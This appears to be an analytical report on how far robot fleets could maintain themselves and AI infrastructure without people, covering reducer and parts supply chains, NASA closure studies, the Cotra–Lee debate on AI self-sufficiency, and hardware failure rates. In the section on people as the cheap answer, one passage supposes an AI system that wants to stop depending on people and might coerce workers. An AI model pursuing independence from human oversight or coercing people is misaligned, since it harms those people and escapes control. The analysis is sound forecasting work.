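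A short working life may even be an advantage. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder argues that an economy that doubles every year should build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because by its later years a machine is a tiny part of a much larger stock. Binder also discussed this preference on Forethought's podcast, in *How fast is post-AGI growth*.

The faster a fleet grows, the less it gains from building robots that last. Maintaining and expanding a fleet takes (g + δ) × K of production per robot each year, where g is the growth rate, δ is the fraction of robots that wear out each year, and K is the cost of building one. At 79% growth, a robot that lasts three years is a better choice than one that lasts ten if it costs at least 21% less to build. At 5% growth, it would have to cost at least 61% less. A fleet that can't get new robots needs the longer-lasting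 ones.

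## Where replacement actuators, bearings and batteries come from

Robots could do all the labor of a repair and still depend on people for the parts. A new elbow actuator contains alloy steel, rare-earth magnets, copper, grease and several chips. Its supply chain runs through mines, refineries and factories in many countries, and people work at every step.

### From steel bar to reducer

The flexspline, the thin steel cup in a strain wave gear, is one of the hardest parts of a robot to make. A steel mill melts iron with nickel, chromium and molybdenum and rolls the alloy into bars. EMAG's *Flexspline machining for harmonic reducers*, a guide from a German maker of machine tools, describes the rest of the process:

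1. A lathe turns the steel into a rough cup.
2. A furnace hardens and tempers the cup. Liquid nitrogen then chills it, and a second tempering follows at a lower temperature.
3. A lathe cuts the hardened surfaces to size, and a hot oil bath relieves the stress in the metal.
4. A honing machine smooths the inside of the cup, which later steps use as their reference surface.
5. A hobbing machine cuts 100 to 400 teeth around the outside with a rotating carbide cutter.
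6. Other machines remove the burrs and clean the part.

The wall of a flexspline's cup is usually less than a millimeter thick, so an ordinary clamp would bend it and spoil the teeth. EMAG's machines hold the cup from the inside on a mandrel that expands evenly under oil pressure. The mandrel may wobble by no more than 3 to 5 micrometers, and the finished cup by no more than 5. A fleet that made its own flexsplines would therefore need a supply of carbide cutters and precise mandrels, which wear out too, and instruments that can measure micrometers.

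Humanoids also use planetary reducers, in which several small gears roll around a central one. EMAG's *Precision components for humanoid robots* describes a shorter process for making these gears. A machine cuts the teeth, a furnace hardens their surface, and grinding or a similar process brings them to their final shape.

People still set up the machines, change worn cutters, inspect the gears and assemble the joints. At a conference in August 2026, the head of Schaeffler's Chinese business said machining reducers was too slow for mass production and that the German supplier had found a way to stamp them instead. Assembling one joint still takes dozens of bolts, according to 科学网's *人形机器人瞄准百万台产量，关键核心零部件升级迫在眉睫* (2026).

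A few companies make a large share of the world's precision reducers. Nabtesco, a Japanese company, says in *More than 12 million references for excellent work* that more than 60% of industrial robots contain its gears. In *Producing high-precision products through a process of processing and measurements*, an undated article from Japan's space agency, JAXA, the makers of the Harmonic Drive claim 30% to 40% of the world market in industrial robots. The two shares can overlap because one arm may use both kinds of gear.

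New capacity takes years to build. In 2022, Nabtesco announced a 47-billion-yen (€360 million) plant that would double its capacity to two million gearboxes a year. *New plant for production of precision gears* projected about a year of construction and full output in 2026. The Chinese company Leaderdrive planned to add capacity for a million strain wave reducers a year, but has postponed completion from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028.

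Leaderdrive's sales rose 39% in the first half of 2026, so it isn't short of orders. 虎嗅's *宇树加大采购谐波减速器，绿的谐波赴港上市并拓展产品线* (2026) attributes the delay to the variety of humanoid designs, which makes switching quickly between models more important than volume. Leaderdrive's rival Laifual shipped 239,500 reducers in the same six months, 112% more than a year earlier, and cut the cost of making each one by 27% to 351 yuan (about $53).

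Much, but not all, of the growth in this industry is in China. Liao (2026), in *Humanoid robot demand boosts planetary gear reducers*, reports double-digit profit growth at the Taiwanese maker Apex Dynamics. Lin (2026), in *US humanoid supply chains pivot away from China*, describes Taiwanese suppliers moving from single parts to whole actuator modules. Buying modules would be more convenient for a robot workshop, but would leave it dependent on whoever makes the parts inside them.

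### Bearings, batteries, magnets and chips

Most ball bearings start as steel with about 1% carbon and 1.5% chromium. The mill draws dissolved gas out of the molten steel under vacuum, partly to reduce the tiny oxide particles where fatigue cracks begin. At the bearing factory, machines forge and turn the rings, furnaces harden them, and grinders finish the tracks. Machines also press balls from wire and roll them between grooved plates until they are round to within a fraction of a micrometer. Much of the work is automatic, but people adjust the grinders and deal with bad batches. The largest producers are Swedish, German, Japanese and American, and China also makes a great many bearings.

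Bearing factories need bearings themselves, because the spindles of their precision grinders turn on them. Reducer factories also need bearings, including a special thin one for each strain wave gear. A shortage of that type could stop a reducer plant even if other bearings were plentiful.

A battery pack has a longer supply chain. Australia and Chile supply much of the lithium, Indonesia most of the nickel, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo most of the cobalt. Chemical plants, mainly in China, purify these metals and turn them into electrode powders. In a cell factory, machines coat the powders onto metal foil, dry and roll it, cut it, and wind or stack it into cells. They then add a liquid electrolyte in very dry air, because moisture would react with it to form acid. Computer-controlled equipment slowly charges the cells for the first time. China makes more than three-quarters of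 the world's lithium-ion cells and an even larger share of some electrode materials.

The strongest motor magnets contain iron, boron and the rare earth neodymium, often with a little dysprosium or terbium to help them withstand heat. Rare earths are so chemically similar that a refinery may need hundreds of tanks to separate them. Magnet factories grind the alloy to a fine powder, press it in a magnetic field, bake it into a solid block and coat it to prevent rust. China makes about 90% of these magnets, and in April 2025 began requiring export licenses for several rare earths and magnets made with them. Magnets seldom wear out, so a workshop could reuse magnets from failed motors.

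Each joint also has a small processor, power transistors that switch the motor current, and a chip that reads the encoder. These are much simpler than AI processors and come from older production lines in the United States, Europe, Japan, Taiwan and China. These lines still need clean rooms, very pure silicon and chemicals, and hundreds of processing steps, so joint chips belong to the chip supply stage of infrastructure autonomy.

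### Which parts limit production

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared the world's output of robot components with the number each robot needs. It estimated that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, with production doubling every six months. The world makes tens of billions of bearings and two billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year, which would be enough for far more humanoids.

Planetary and cycloidal reducers limit humanoid production the most. Factories make about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year. A typical humanoid, as Epoch AI describes it, has six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, so the supply of either type would run out at 500,000 humanoids a year. There would be enough strain wave gears for about a million humanoids, enough torque sensors and precise encoders for 1.25 million each, and enough servo motors for about 4.5 million.

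These ceilings assume that humanoids get every reducer in the world. The figure for cycloidal reducers may be too low, however, because Nabtesco alone planned to have the capacity to make two million a year by 2026. The announcement doesn't show whether it reached that capacity or whether the plant runs at full capacity.

Epoch AI expects reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and thinks a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold. It notes that reducers require accuracy in micrometers, not nanometers, and can be made without clean rooms. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* describes the suppliers of many critical humanoid parts as being at an early stage. A shortage of these parts would probably ease with investment, because the methods for making them already exist.

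### Replacement demand

Epoch AI's estimate covers new robots, but a large fleet also needs parts for repairs. If N robots each have n reducers of one kind, run h hours a year, and need each reducer replaced every L hours on average, then

replacements per year = N × n × h / L

Take one million humanoids that run 20 hours a day, or 7,300 hours a year, and need their reducers replaced every 10,000 hours. They would use up about 4.4 million planetary and 2.9 million cycloidal reducers a year, or 146% of current output. The factories couldn't maintain this fleet even if nobody built another robot. The result depends heavily on the assumed life:

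| Average reducer life | Planetary reducers needed a year | Cycloidal reducers needed a year | Share of current output | Largest fleet that current output could maintain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 hours | 8.8 million | 5.8 million | 292% | 340,000 |
| 10,000 hours | 4.4 million | 2.9 million | 146% | 680,000 |
| 20,000 hours | 2.2 million | 1.5 million | 73% | 1.4 million |
| 35,000 hours | 1.3 million | 0.8 million | 42% | 2.4 million |
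| 50,000 hours | 0.9 million | 0.6 million | 29% | 3.4 million |

Evidence on reducer life supports several of these rows. *Introducing Kinematic Fundamentals of Strain Wave Gear for Robotic Arm Joint* gives strain wave gears an average design life of more than 10,000 hours. Schneider Electric replaces the main gearboxes of its robots at 20,000 hours, and Harmonic Drive's median lives at rated load are 35,000 and 50,000 hours. These figures don't cover planetary or cycloidal reducers in walking robots, which may suffer more from shocks. The 10,000-hour case is therefore plausible but probably somewhat pessimistic for a mature design.

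Making reducers last longer stops lowering demand for them once they outlast the rest of the robot. If each humanoid lasts five years, or 36,500 operating hours, a fleet of one million needs 200,000 new robots a year, which contain 1.2 million planetary reducers. A reducer that lasts 50,000 hours lowers that number only if someone moves it from the old robot to a new one.

Replacing worn reducers also limits how much a growing reducer industry can add to the fleet. If output doubles, the industry can supply reducer sets for a million humanoids a year. If reducers last 10,000 hours, maintaining the first million robots takes 730,000 sets a year, leaving enough for 270,000 new robots. If output quadruples, the industry can supply 1.27 million new robots a year at first, but growth stops at a fleet of about 2.7 million, when replacements use all the reducers produced.

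By the same calculation, bearings and batteries would remain plentiful. If each of the million humanoids has 100 bearings that need replacing every 10,000 hours, the fleet needs 73 million a year, less than 1% of world output. If each battery pack stores two kilowatt-hours and lasts 1,800 working hours, the fleet uses four million packs a year, or 0.4% of the world's battery production.

Hands could be a bigger problem than these totals suggest. Epoch AI assumes fairly simple hands for its typical humanoid and notes that very dexterous ones could triple the number of reducers per robot. Replacement demand could grow by even more. If a robot's two hands each had 20 finger gearboxes and lasted two months, it would use up 240 finger gearboxes a year, compared with about seven of its planetary and cycloidal reducers. Existing gear factories may also be unable to make such small gears in quantity.

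### Stockpiles

The operator of a small fleet could afford to stock years of spare strain wave gears. Epoch AI's figures imply 12 of these gears per humanoid. If each robot runs 7,300 hours a year and each gear lasts 10,000 hours, a robot would need 88 replacements in ten years. Laifual's costs and profit margin imply a price of about 500 yuan per gear, so ten years' supply would cost about 44,000 yuan ($6,600) per robot. But the same stockpile for a million humanoids would take more than seven years of world production.

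The storeroom also has to hold the right mix of parts, so a design with fewer kinds of parts needs a smaller stockpile and is less likely to run out. Suppose a fleet uses ten kinds of actuator and expects ten random failures of each kind before the next delivery. It needs 15 spares of each kind, or 150 in all, for each kind to have a 95% chance of lasting until then. The chance that all ten kinds last is only about 60%. If all the actuators were identical, 117 spares would give the whole fleet a 95% chance.

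Some parts age on the shelf. These are rough rules of thumb for cool, dry storage:

| Part | What happens in storage | Shelf life |
|---|---|---|
| Steel gears and magnets | They rust if the protective oil or coating fails | Decades |
| Circuit boards | Moisture corrodes contacts, and some capacitors weaken | About ten years or more |
| Rubber seals | The rubber hardens and cracks | 5 to 15 years, longer for some types |
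| Greased bearings and reducers | Oil separates from the grease | 3 to 5 years, then fresh grease |
| Lithium-ion packs | They lose capacity | Several years |

A pack that loses 3% of its remaining capacity a year falls to about 80% of its original capacity after seven years, and packs are usually considered worn out at that level. Changing the robot would therefore help more than storing extra packs. The wheeled robot described earlier, running 7,300 hours a year, would need a new iron phosphate pack only about every three years.

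### Salvage, refurbishing and simpler robots

If deliveries stop, robots can also supply spares. Suppose the storeroom is empty and each robot has ten reducers, which fail at random after 10,000 hours on average. Without salvage, a robot stops at its first reducer failure, after 1,000 hours on average. Moving the nine good reducers from each stopped robot into others raises the average to 10,000 working hours per original robot. The number of working robots still halves about every 6,900 hours, or a little over 11 months at this rate of use.

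Real fleets would gain less, because salvaged reducers are already partly worn and a robot may need a wrist reducer when only knee reducers are left.

Refurbishing makes better use of a worn reducer. In a strain wave gear, the thin ball bearing normally wears out first, so a workshop could replace the bearing and grease and keep the toothed parts if they are undamaged. Similar repairs might work for some planetary and cycloidal reducers. In the 10,000-hour case, current output could supply the remaining replacements if just under a third of worn reducers were refurbished and lasted as long as new ones. The fleet would have to be able to make repairs inside a module, and it would still need new bearings and seals.

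Simpler robots need fewer parts. Epoch AI's humanoid uses planetary reducers in heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, so a robot on wheels would avoid many of them. A robot with two-fingered grippers would also need fewer finger gears.

### Closure

Eventually the fleet has to make parts or import them. Engineers began to study this problem in detail for the Moon, where imports are extremely expensive. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports the results of a 1980 NASA summer study. One of the study's teams designed a 100-ton "seed" factory that would use lunar soil and sunlight to copy itself in a year. The seed included four tons of mobile robots for assembly and repair.

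The team asked how much of itself such a factory could make, a measure called closure. A factory with full parts closure can make every part of every machine it contains. It must also make enough of each part, and fast enough. Adding a machine to make a missing part can create new gaps, since a grinder needs bearings, and the machine that makes the bearings needs its own parts. The list of parts is finite if each requires, on average, less than one new kind of part to make it, and endless otherwise. Total repair work is similarly finite when the maintenance load is below 100%.

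The team concluded that full closure was possible in principle, because Earth's industrial economy already makes all its own machines. The team didn't prove that a 100-ton factory could do the same. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, estimates that the seed would contain about a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds. Listing them all would have taken tens of thousands of hours, so the team instead argued that four processes (plaster casting, vapor deposition, extrusion and laser machining) could make most of the parts.

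That argument is harder to apply to robot gears. The plaster molds would be accurate to about 0.1 millimeters on small parts, while EMAG allows a flexspline to wobble by only 0.005 millimeters. The laser would have to correct the remaining error on the flexspline, which is a thin, flexible cup. The appendix recommends specifying no more accuracy than a part needs, which is a good way to simplify most of a factory but doesn't help with a gear that needs micrometer accuracy.

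The NASA team reviewed earlier studies, which found that space factories could make 90% to 96% of what they needed. The team called the rest "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that a body needs in small amounts but can't make. Its examples were ball bearings, microelectronics and precision instruments, all of which robot joints contain.

The last few percent of raw materials are also disproportionately hard to obtain. To get 90% of the materials for a copy of itself, the lunar factory would need to process 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. To get all of them, it would need to process 45 kilograms if its design used 18 chemical elements, or 2,984 kilograms if it used the 84 elements that American industry used. Ores on Earth are much richer, but avoiding rare elements would simplify a robot's supply chain here too.

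Importing vitamin parts, the ones a fleet can't make itself, works well while the fleet stays small. If the chips in each actuator weigh ten grams, one million humanoids that each replace ten actuators every 10,000 hours would need 73 metric tons of replacement chips a year, which would fit in a few trucks. Chips also keep well, so a fleet could make its own heavy steel parts and store years of chips. But if the fleet doubles every year, a stock that would have lasted ten years at the fleet's original size runs out in about three.

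Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, found the same problem with a growing lunar industry. They agree that nearly full closure is much easier than full closure, but calculate that even tiny computer chips become too expensive to launch within a few decades. Their plan therefore reduces imports in stages. The first machines arrive complete, later ones need only imported boxes of electronics, and then the lunar industry makes its own circuit boards and imports the chips. It makes chips last, once it can build the lithography machines. The plan starts with as little as 12 metric tons of equipment, but assumes that robots will greatly improve.

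Another approach is to redesign the machine to avoid the parts that are hardest to make. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has proposed using vacuum tubes instead of chips in a lunar factory. In *Researchers Developing Self-Replicating 3D Printers for the Moon*, Ellery calls making solid-state electronics on the Moon "virtually impossible", whereas tubes need only nickel, tungsten, glass and Kovar, an alloy that seals well to glass. For magnetic parts, the materials list in *Life without organic molecules* includes silicon steel and cobalt ferrite instead of rare earths.

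Ellery (2020), in *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods*, treats 3D-printed electric motors as the key to self-replication. Minnick, LaRocco and colleagues, in *3D Printed Control and Actuation for Distributed Manufacturing and Self-Replication*, have since built a printer that can make motors, solenoids and memory, where earlier self-replicating printers made only structural parts. But *Are self replicating machines feasible* points out that full closure also includes every tool needed to make the parts. Simple substitutes also have drawbacks in a robot. Vacuum tubes are bulky and use a lot of power, and a motor with weaker magnets must be heavier to produce the same torque, which puts more load on the gears.

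Closure by mass, the share of products' mass made locally, can overstate how independent a fleet is. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) notes that a factory which makes 99% of its products' mass locally can still depend completely on deliveries of the other 1%, such as electronics and seals. It proposes stating how long the system can run without deliveries, and calling it self-sustaining only once it can renew those parts too. A fleet with ten years of chips, seven years of usable batteries and four years of seals could run for four years, or longer if it could make its own seals.

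## Whether robot self-maintenance comes before or after the other stages

Much of the disagreement about when robot self-maintenance will arrive comes from people having different time spans in mind. Suppose a data center's robots replace its failed servers, change one another's wrists and have four years of parts in a storeroom. The fleet is self-maintaining if the test is whether the data center could get through a month without people, but not if the test is whether it could run forever.

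Robot self-maintenance might come before the other stages of infrastructure autonomy, because every stage stops when its robots wear out. It might come at the same time as data-center upkeep, because both need the same manual skill. It might come late, because people remain the cheapest way to fix rare and varied breakdowns. Or it might not be a separate stage, because an operator can replace cheap robots instead of repairing them.

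### Maintenance before everything else

Without repairs, half of the upkeep robots assumed earlier would stop within 19 days if they ran around the clock and each had a part fail every 645 hours on average. So if the test of a stage is what happens when the people leave, no stage is complete until its robots can keep one another working.

In orbit, the cost of human technicians largely forces robot self-maintenance to come at the start. Tomaswick (2026), in *Robots, Not Astronauts, Will Have to Fix Space Data Centers*, reports Turyshev's estimate that a crew of four to six technicians would cost $500 million to $1.5 billion a year. Turyshev's design therefore includes spare robots and replaceable joints from the first megawatt.

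On Earth, where a technician costs about $100,000 a year, companies are automating in the opposite order, starting with data center work rather than robot repair. According to TechRepublic, Meta is testing robots from Watney, Kinova and ABB for swapping cables, restarting servers, reseating hardware and cutting power to equipment. Techstrong IT reports that some robots already move server racks and track inventory. Google is also testing robots for managing hard drives and equipment, according to Data Center Dynamics. These projects don't have to wait for robots that repair robots, because the companies can hire people to make the repairs.

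A stage therefore needs robot maintenance in order to last without people, but it can begin without it.

### The same skill as data-center upkeep

Replacing a server part and replacing a robot's wrist both involve finding the part, gripping it, disconnecting it, fitting a new one and testing the result. A robot that can do one of these jobs might soon learn the other.

Microsoft's work on data-center robots illustrates what the server job involves. Hong and colleagues explain that when a network link fails, technicians start with the easiest remedy, which is to pull the transceiver out of its socket, wait a few seconds and push it back in. This restarts the transceiver and can improve the electrical contact, and it works surprisingly often. If the link fails again, they clean the transceiver and the end of the fiber. After that they replace the transceiver and the cable, and finally the network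 card or switch.

The Microsoft prototypes handle the first two steps. One robot slides a slim gripper between the cables and pulls out the transceiver by its tab. Another separates the fiber from the transceiver, inspects and cleans both, and puts them back together. It inspects eight fiber cores in less than 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person. The whole operation takes a few minutes. If the robot can't confirm that the parts are clean, it requests human help.

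Variety was one of the biggest difficulties. Large data centers contain tens of transceiver designs that plug in the same way but differ in the shape and stiffness of the part that a person grips. A fleet of identical robots would be easier to handle in this respect. In most others, a robot module is harder:

| | Server component | Robot module |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A known slot in a fixed rack | On a robot that may have stopped anywhere, in any pose |
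| Easiest remedy | Reseating or a restart | A restart, which doesn't help a worn part |
| Connection | Usually a standard plug and latch | Usually screws, cables and seals that differ between makers |
| Support during the work | The rack holds everything else in place | Something has to hold the robot and the loose limb |
| After the exchange | An electronic self-test | Recalibration and a movement test |

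Robots would also get much less practice at repairing robots than at repairing computers. In Turyshev's one-megawatt data center, about 70 parts a year fail or reach the end of their lives. Only 1.2 of them are major robot units, though these take 11% to 14% of the robot-hours spent on unplanned replacements. Scheduled replacements add another 323 to 349 operations a year, more than half of them on computing and storage modules. An operator with a limited budget for automation would therefore automate computer repairs first.

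Robots that can maintain a data center won't automatically be able to repair each other, either. Robot arms have exchanged batteries in space, but none has repaired a disabled maintenance robot. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* lists what such a repair would require: joints that another machine can release from outside, interchangeable actuators and controllers, independent power and data, and access for calibration. These are mostly features of the broken robot rather than skills of the one repairing it. Module exchange could therefore follow soon after data-center upkeep if makers built these features in, but it could take much longer if they didn't.

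Robots may have to be able to move broken robots by the time they take over all data-center upkeep. At the highest level of automation on Hong and colleagues' scale, nobody needs to enter the halls, so designers can pack the equipment more densely instead of leaving room for people. A robot that broke down in such a hall could block an aisle until another robot pulled it out, though a technician could still repair it in a workshop next door.

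### People as the cheap answer

A hundred upkeep robots that each run 8,000 hours a year would have about 1,240 module failures. If each repair takes a technician two hours, the work would require about 1.4 full-time technicians. At the salaries Watney has advertised, they would cost $110,000 to $180,000 a year, or less than $2,000 per robot. Staffing every shift would cost several times as much, but probably still less than teaching robots to handle every kind of fault. Repairs for rare faults are the least attractive to automate, because automating each one saves little labor and robots have few examples to learn from.

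On this view, robots take over the common repairs while people keep doing the unusual ones for a long time. But low wages only give a company a reason not to automate a repair; they don't make automation impossible. If a general-purpose robot can learn repair work along with many other jobs, the savings from repair alone don't have to cover the cost of developing it. The incentive to automate also grows if technicians become scarce, or if an AI system wants to stop depending on people, although it might instead pay or coerce some of them to do the repairs.

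### The debate between Cotra and Lee

In a 2026 discussion moderated by Clara Collier, Cotra and Lee disagreed about how long AI will need people. Cotra thought AI would more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee gave this less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. Lee's median estimate was 50 years, with a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

One source of the disagreement was whether robots are limited more by their AI or by their bodies. Cotra leaned toward AI, which she thinks was also what limited self-driving cars. Makers already produce humanoids by the thousands or tens of thousands, so if AI became good enough to operate existing bodies, many might be available. She acknowledged that hands and touch sensing could turn out to be too poor, and wanted to know whether someone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle would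 be cost, which manufacturing experience could bring down.

Lee thought robot bodies were far worse than human ones at handling objects and far behind them in energy efficiency, reliability and repair cost. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Even after someone built a humanoid with all the necessary abilities, Lee expected it to take 10 to 20 years to put 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired ones into service.

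Lee's main example was Starship, whose delivery robots are boxes on wheels that carry lunches along sidewalks at four miles an hour. Six years earlier, Lee had seen them at George Mason University and written that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though the hardware needed no breakthrough. Lee suspected that three things had slowed the spread: the engineering needed to make the robots reliable and easy to repair, the human labor of maintaining them, and thin profits. But he said he couldn't tell exactly why, so the example is better evidence that robots spread slowly than that repair is the cause.

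Cotra asked whether, once robot bodies were good enough, a steady doubling of production would justify extrapolating to the number AI needs. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth and falling costs are fairly predictable, but saw durability as a separate problem. A robot that had to return to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor wouldn't be economically viable, however many the factory made.

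The evidence on robot hands partly supports both Lee and Cotra. Hands that last one to three months are as much of a problem as Lee's elbow motor. But linkage hands have improved four- to sixfold in a year, which is the kind of trend Cotra wanted to see on a graph.

They also discussed an easier milestone, in which AI systems direct people who wear cameras and earpieces. Cotra suggested that a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did most of the work. Lee thought it would take tens of millions of people, because the work is scattered. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody would still have to be there for the last 1%. Lee conceded that an AI population needing only a thousand humanoid bodies could get by with robots that broke down once a week and "just constantly repair or replace them".

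The need for parts, rather than labor, explains Lee's distinction. A robot that runs continuously and fails once a week has an MTBF of 168 hours. If each repair takes ten robot-hours, the maintenance load is about 6%, whether the fleet has a thousand robots or ten million. But the number of parts needed grows with the fleet. At one replacement module per failure, a thousand robots would need about 52,000 modules a year, which one factory or a large storeroom could supply. Ten million robots would need 520 million. If even one in a hundred of those modules contained a planetary reducer, the fleet would use more reducers a year than the world now makes.

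Lee also saw an obstacle in the knowledge that experienced workers never write down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thought the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies would train AI on jobs that rely on this knowledge because automating them is profitable, and that AI systems might become good enough at learning to work out an unfamiliar task by trial and error. The same dispute applies to repairing robots. AI has a good start if the necessary knowledge is mostly in manuals and sensor logs, but it would have to relearn anything technicians know only by touch and sound.

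Lee and Cotra largely agreed on what would change their minds. Both would watch the number of humanoids, and Lee would look especially at their cost and repairability. He thought that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned machines, for example with bigger knobs. Cotra wanted a map of the whole AI supply chain showing how many people it still needs, which she guessed was tens of millions. She also thought AI might skip ordinary robots by inventing small, partly biological machines. Lee doubted this would happen soon, but if it did, data on gears and bearings would be of little use in predicting how such machines fail.

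### Replacing robots instead of repairing them

An operator might avoid most repairs by treating robots as disposable. A new robot arrives already calibrated, and nobody has to diagnose the old one. According to Tomaswick, companies planning orbital data centers intend to treat entire satellites as disposable, because their chips will be obsolete in three to five years anyway. In the fast-growing economy Binder describes, cheap equipment with a short life is often the better investment.

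Whether throwing robots away makes sense depends on their price. Hyperscale Data, an American company, plans to buy 143 humanoids for a data-center campus in Michigan for $13.4 million, or about $94,000 each, according to Humanoid Guide's *Hyperscale Data plans OPR-R2 humanoid robot deployment*. Throwing one away every 645 hours would cost about $145 per working hour, far more than a technician's pay. A $10,000 robot thrown away every 5,000 hours would cost $2 per working hour.

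Replacing too much at once can be wasteful. By Turyshev's figures, replacing each five-ton, 100-kilowatt satellite every four years would require 12.5 metric tons of cargo per megawatt per year. Replacing only the computer modules would require 1.25 tons, because the solar panels and radiators still work when the chips are out of date. Similarly, a humanoid's legs still work when its hand breaks. Discarding the hand is often reasonable, but the fleet still has to be able to exchange modules to replace it.

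Disposable robots also depend on a factory. If the hundred-robot fleet discarded a robot at every module failure, it would need 1,240 new ones a year. Something would have to remove the failed robots, unpack the new ones and put them to work. Replacing robots can eliminate most repairs, but a fleet running without people would then depend on robot production much sooner than if it repaired them.

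### Where each maintenance level belongs

The five maintenance levels will probably arrive at different times:

| Maintenance level | Likely place among the stages | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and consumables | Before data-center upkeep is complete | Keeping supplies in stock |
| Exchange of modules | With data-center upkeep or soon after | Robots designed for human repairers |
| Recalibration | With module exchange | References that stay accurate |
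| Repair inside a module | After data-center upkeep, perhaps with robot production | Small parts, seals and dirt |
| Making the parts | With robot production, except for chips | Precision machining and a long supply chain |

Robots already charge themselves routinely, and some humanoids can change their own batteries. Recalibration has to become possible at the same time as module exchange, because a robot with a new but uncalibrated wrist may be no more useful than one with a worn wrist.

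Power upkeep is harder to place in this sequence. Data centers contain many copies of the same equipment under one roof, while power lines and substations are spread over large areas and contain equipment of many ages. Lee lists climbing telephone poles and crawling through tight spaces to connect fibers as work that will still need people, and maintaining power lines is similar. Robots working outdoors would probably break down more often and farther from a workshop, so an operator would have good reason to get module exchange working indoors before relying on robots to maintain the grid.

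Repair inside a module has more in common with robot production than with server maintenance. Rebuilding an actuator requires clean benches, fixtures, presses, fresh grease and a test stand, which an actuator factory also has. Assembly in the factory is easier because every part is new, whereas a repairer also has to judge which old parts are still good. Robots might therefore learn to assemble actuators before they learn to rebuild them.

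Making spare parts belongs with robot production because both use the same factories. Once a fleet can make every spare module, it needs only the frame, the wiring and the final assembly to produce a new robot, and its robots already do much of the same assembly work when they exchange modules. A robot factory without people also needs spares for its own robots, so it would have to set aside part of its output for them.

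Chips are an exception to this pattern. A factory could make every gear and bearing in a robot and still depend on outside suppliers for the chips in its joints. Stored chips can postpone the problem for years, but robot maintenance can't be fully closed until the chip supply is. Chip factories also depend on the robots, because their machines contain motors, bearings and controllers that wear out. Since neither can last indefinitely without the other, the last part of robot maintenance and the last stage of infrastructure autonomy would have to be achieved together.

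### Robots, servers or power: which stops first?

If everyone left and nothing was repaired, power would probably fail first. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes sites that use the grid, their own gas turbines or both, usually with diesel generators as backup. A data center's diesel tanks commonly hold enough for a day or a few days, though some broadcast stations have enough backup fuel and provisions to operate through weeks of blackout (Practical Engineering, 2022). How long the grid and the gas network would run with empty control rooms is much less certain, but both need operators to respond to faults.

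On-site power has its own problems, because AI computing's power demand rises and falls sharply. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) reports that turbines cracked and that operators had to replace batteries within months or even weeks. In Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026), an analyst says that investors know little about how reliable such sites are. Solar power with enough batteries would need no fuel, and the panels could last for decades, but the batteries and power electronics would not.

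A cooling failure leaves even less time to respond. Turyshev calculates that a 5-kilowatt computer module without cooling warms by about 0.4 °C per second, which uses up a 25-degree margin in about a minute. Protective circuits should cut the power in time to save the chips, but the module then stops computing.

The robots would fail next. Broken parts would stop half of them within 19 days, and minor faults could stop them sooner. If they needed help as often as the 96 learning robots did, about once every 35 hours, half would be waiting for a restart within a day. Software could clear some of these faults without anyone touching the robot.

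Servers last longer, although their failure rates vary widely. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Ten produced error codes for which the standard remedy is to reset the GPU, reboot the machine or restart the program, none of which requires physical work. The other seven included unreachable and slow machines. If all seven needed physical repair and none of the ten did, the cluster would need about 9 physical repairs per 100 GPUs a year.

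Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* gives the same figure, based on Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. GPUs and their memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days, equivalent to about 9% of the GPUs a year. The agreement is partly luck, since seven is a small number of failures and some of Meta's 220 may have needed only a restart. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites much higher hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month on IBM's AI clusters, and many of those failures needed repair by the vendor.

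If the rates stayed constant and nobody repaired anything, half the hardware would be gone after these times:

| Failure rate | Share lost in the first year | Time until half is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 9% a year, from Meta's data | 9% | 7.3 years |
| 2% a month, IBM's lower figure | 22% | 2.9 years |
| 5% a month, IBM's higher figure | 46% | 1.1 years |

Older machines suggest that the longest of these times is realistic for well-cooled hardware. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traces a popular claim that GPUs last three years at most to an anonymous Google architect, and cites Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, as counterevidence. More than 95% of the GPUs in Titan's best-cooled section survived three years. After six years, more than 90% had survived in the coolest positions and more than 60% in the warmest. Newer GPUs draw more power, so they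 may not last as long.

A data center can lose useful capacity faster than it loses GPUs. AI servers typically hold eight GPUs. If 9% of GPUs fail each year, the chance that all eight in a server survive the first year is 0.91⁸, or 47%. If one failed GPU disabled the whole server, half the servers would be out of service after 11 months. Software that can use the remaining seven GPUs avoids most of that loss.

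The kind of work the GPUs do matters too. *MCCL* (2026) estimates that a training job on 100,000 GPUs would meet its first failure in less than half an hour, even if each network link lasted five years on average. Such a job needs software that can work around a failure and carry on. If the same GPUs ran thousands of separate copies of an AI model, a broken link would affect only one or a few copies. Training also uses up spare machines quickly. The cluster in Lablup's study used 60 machines, with three in reserve. If seven machines broke every 55 days, the reserve would last about 24 days, after which the job would have to continue on fewer machines.

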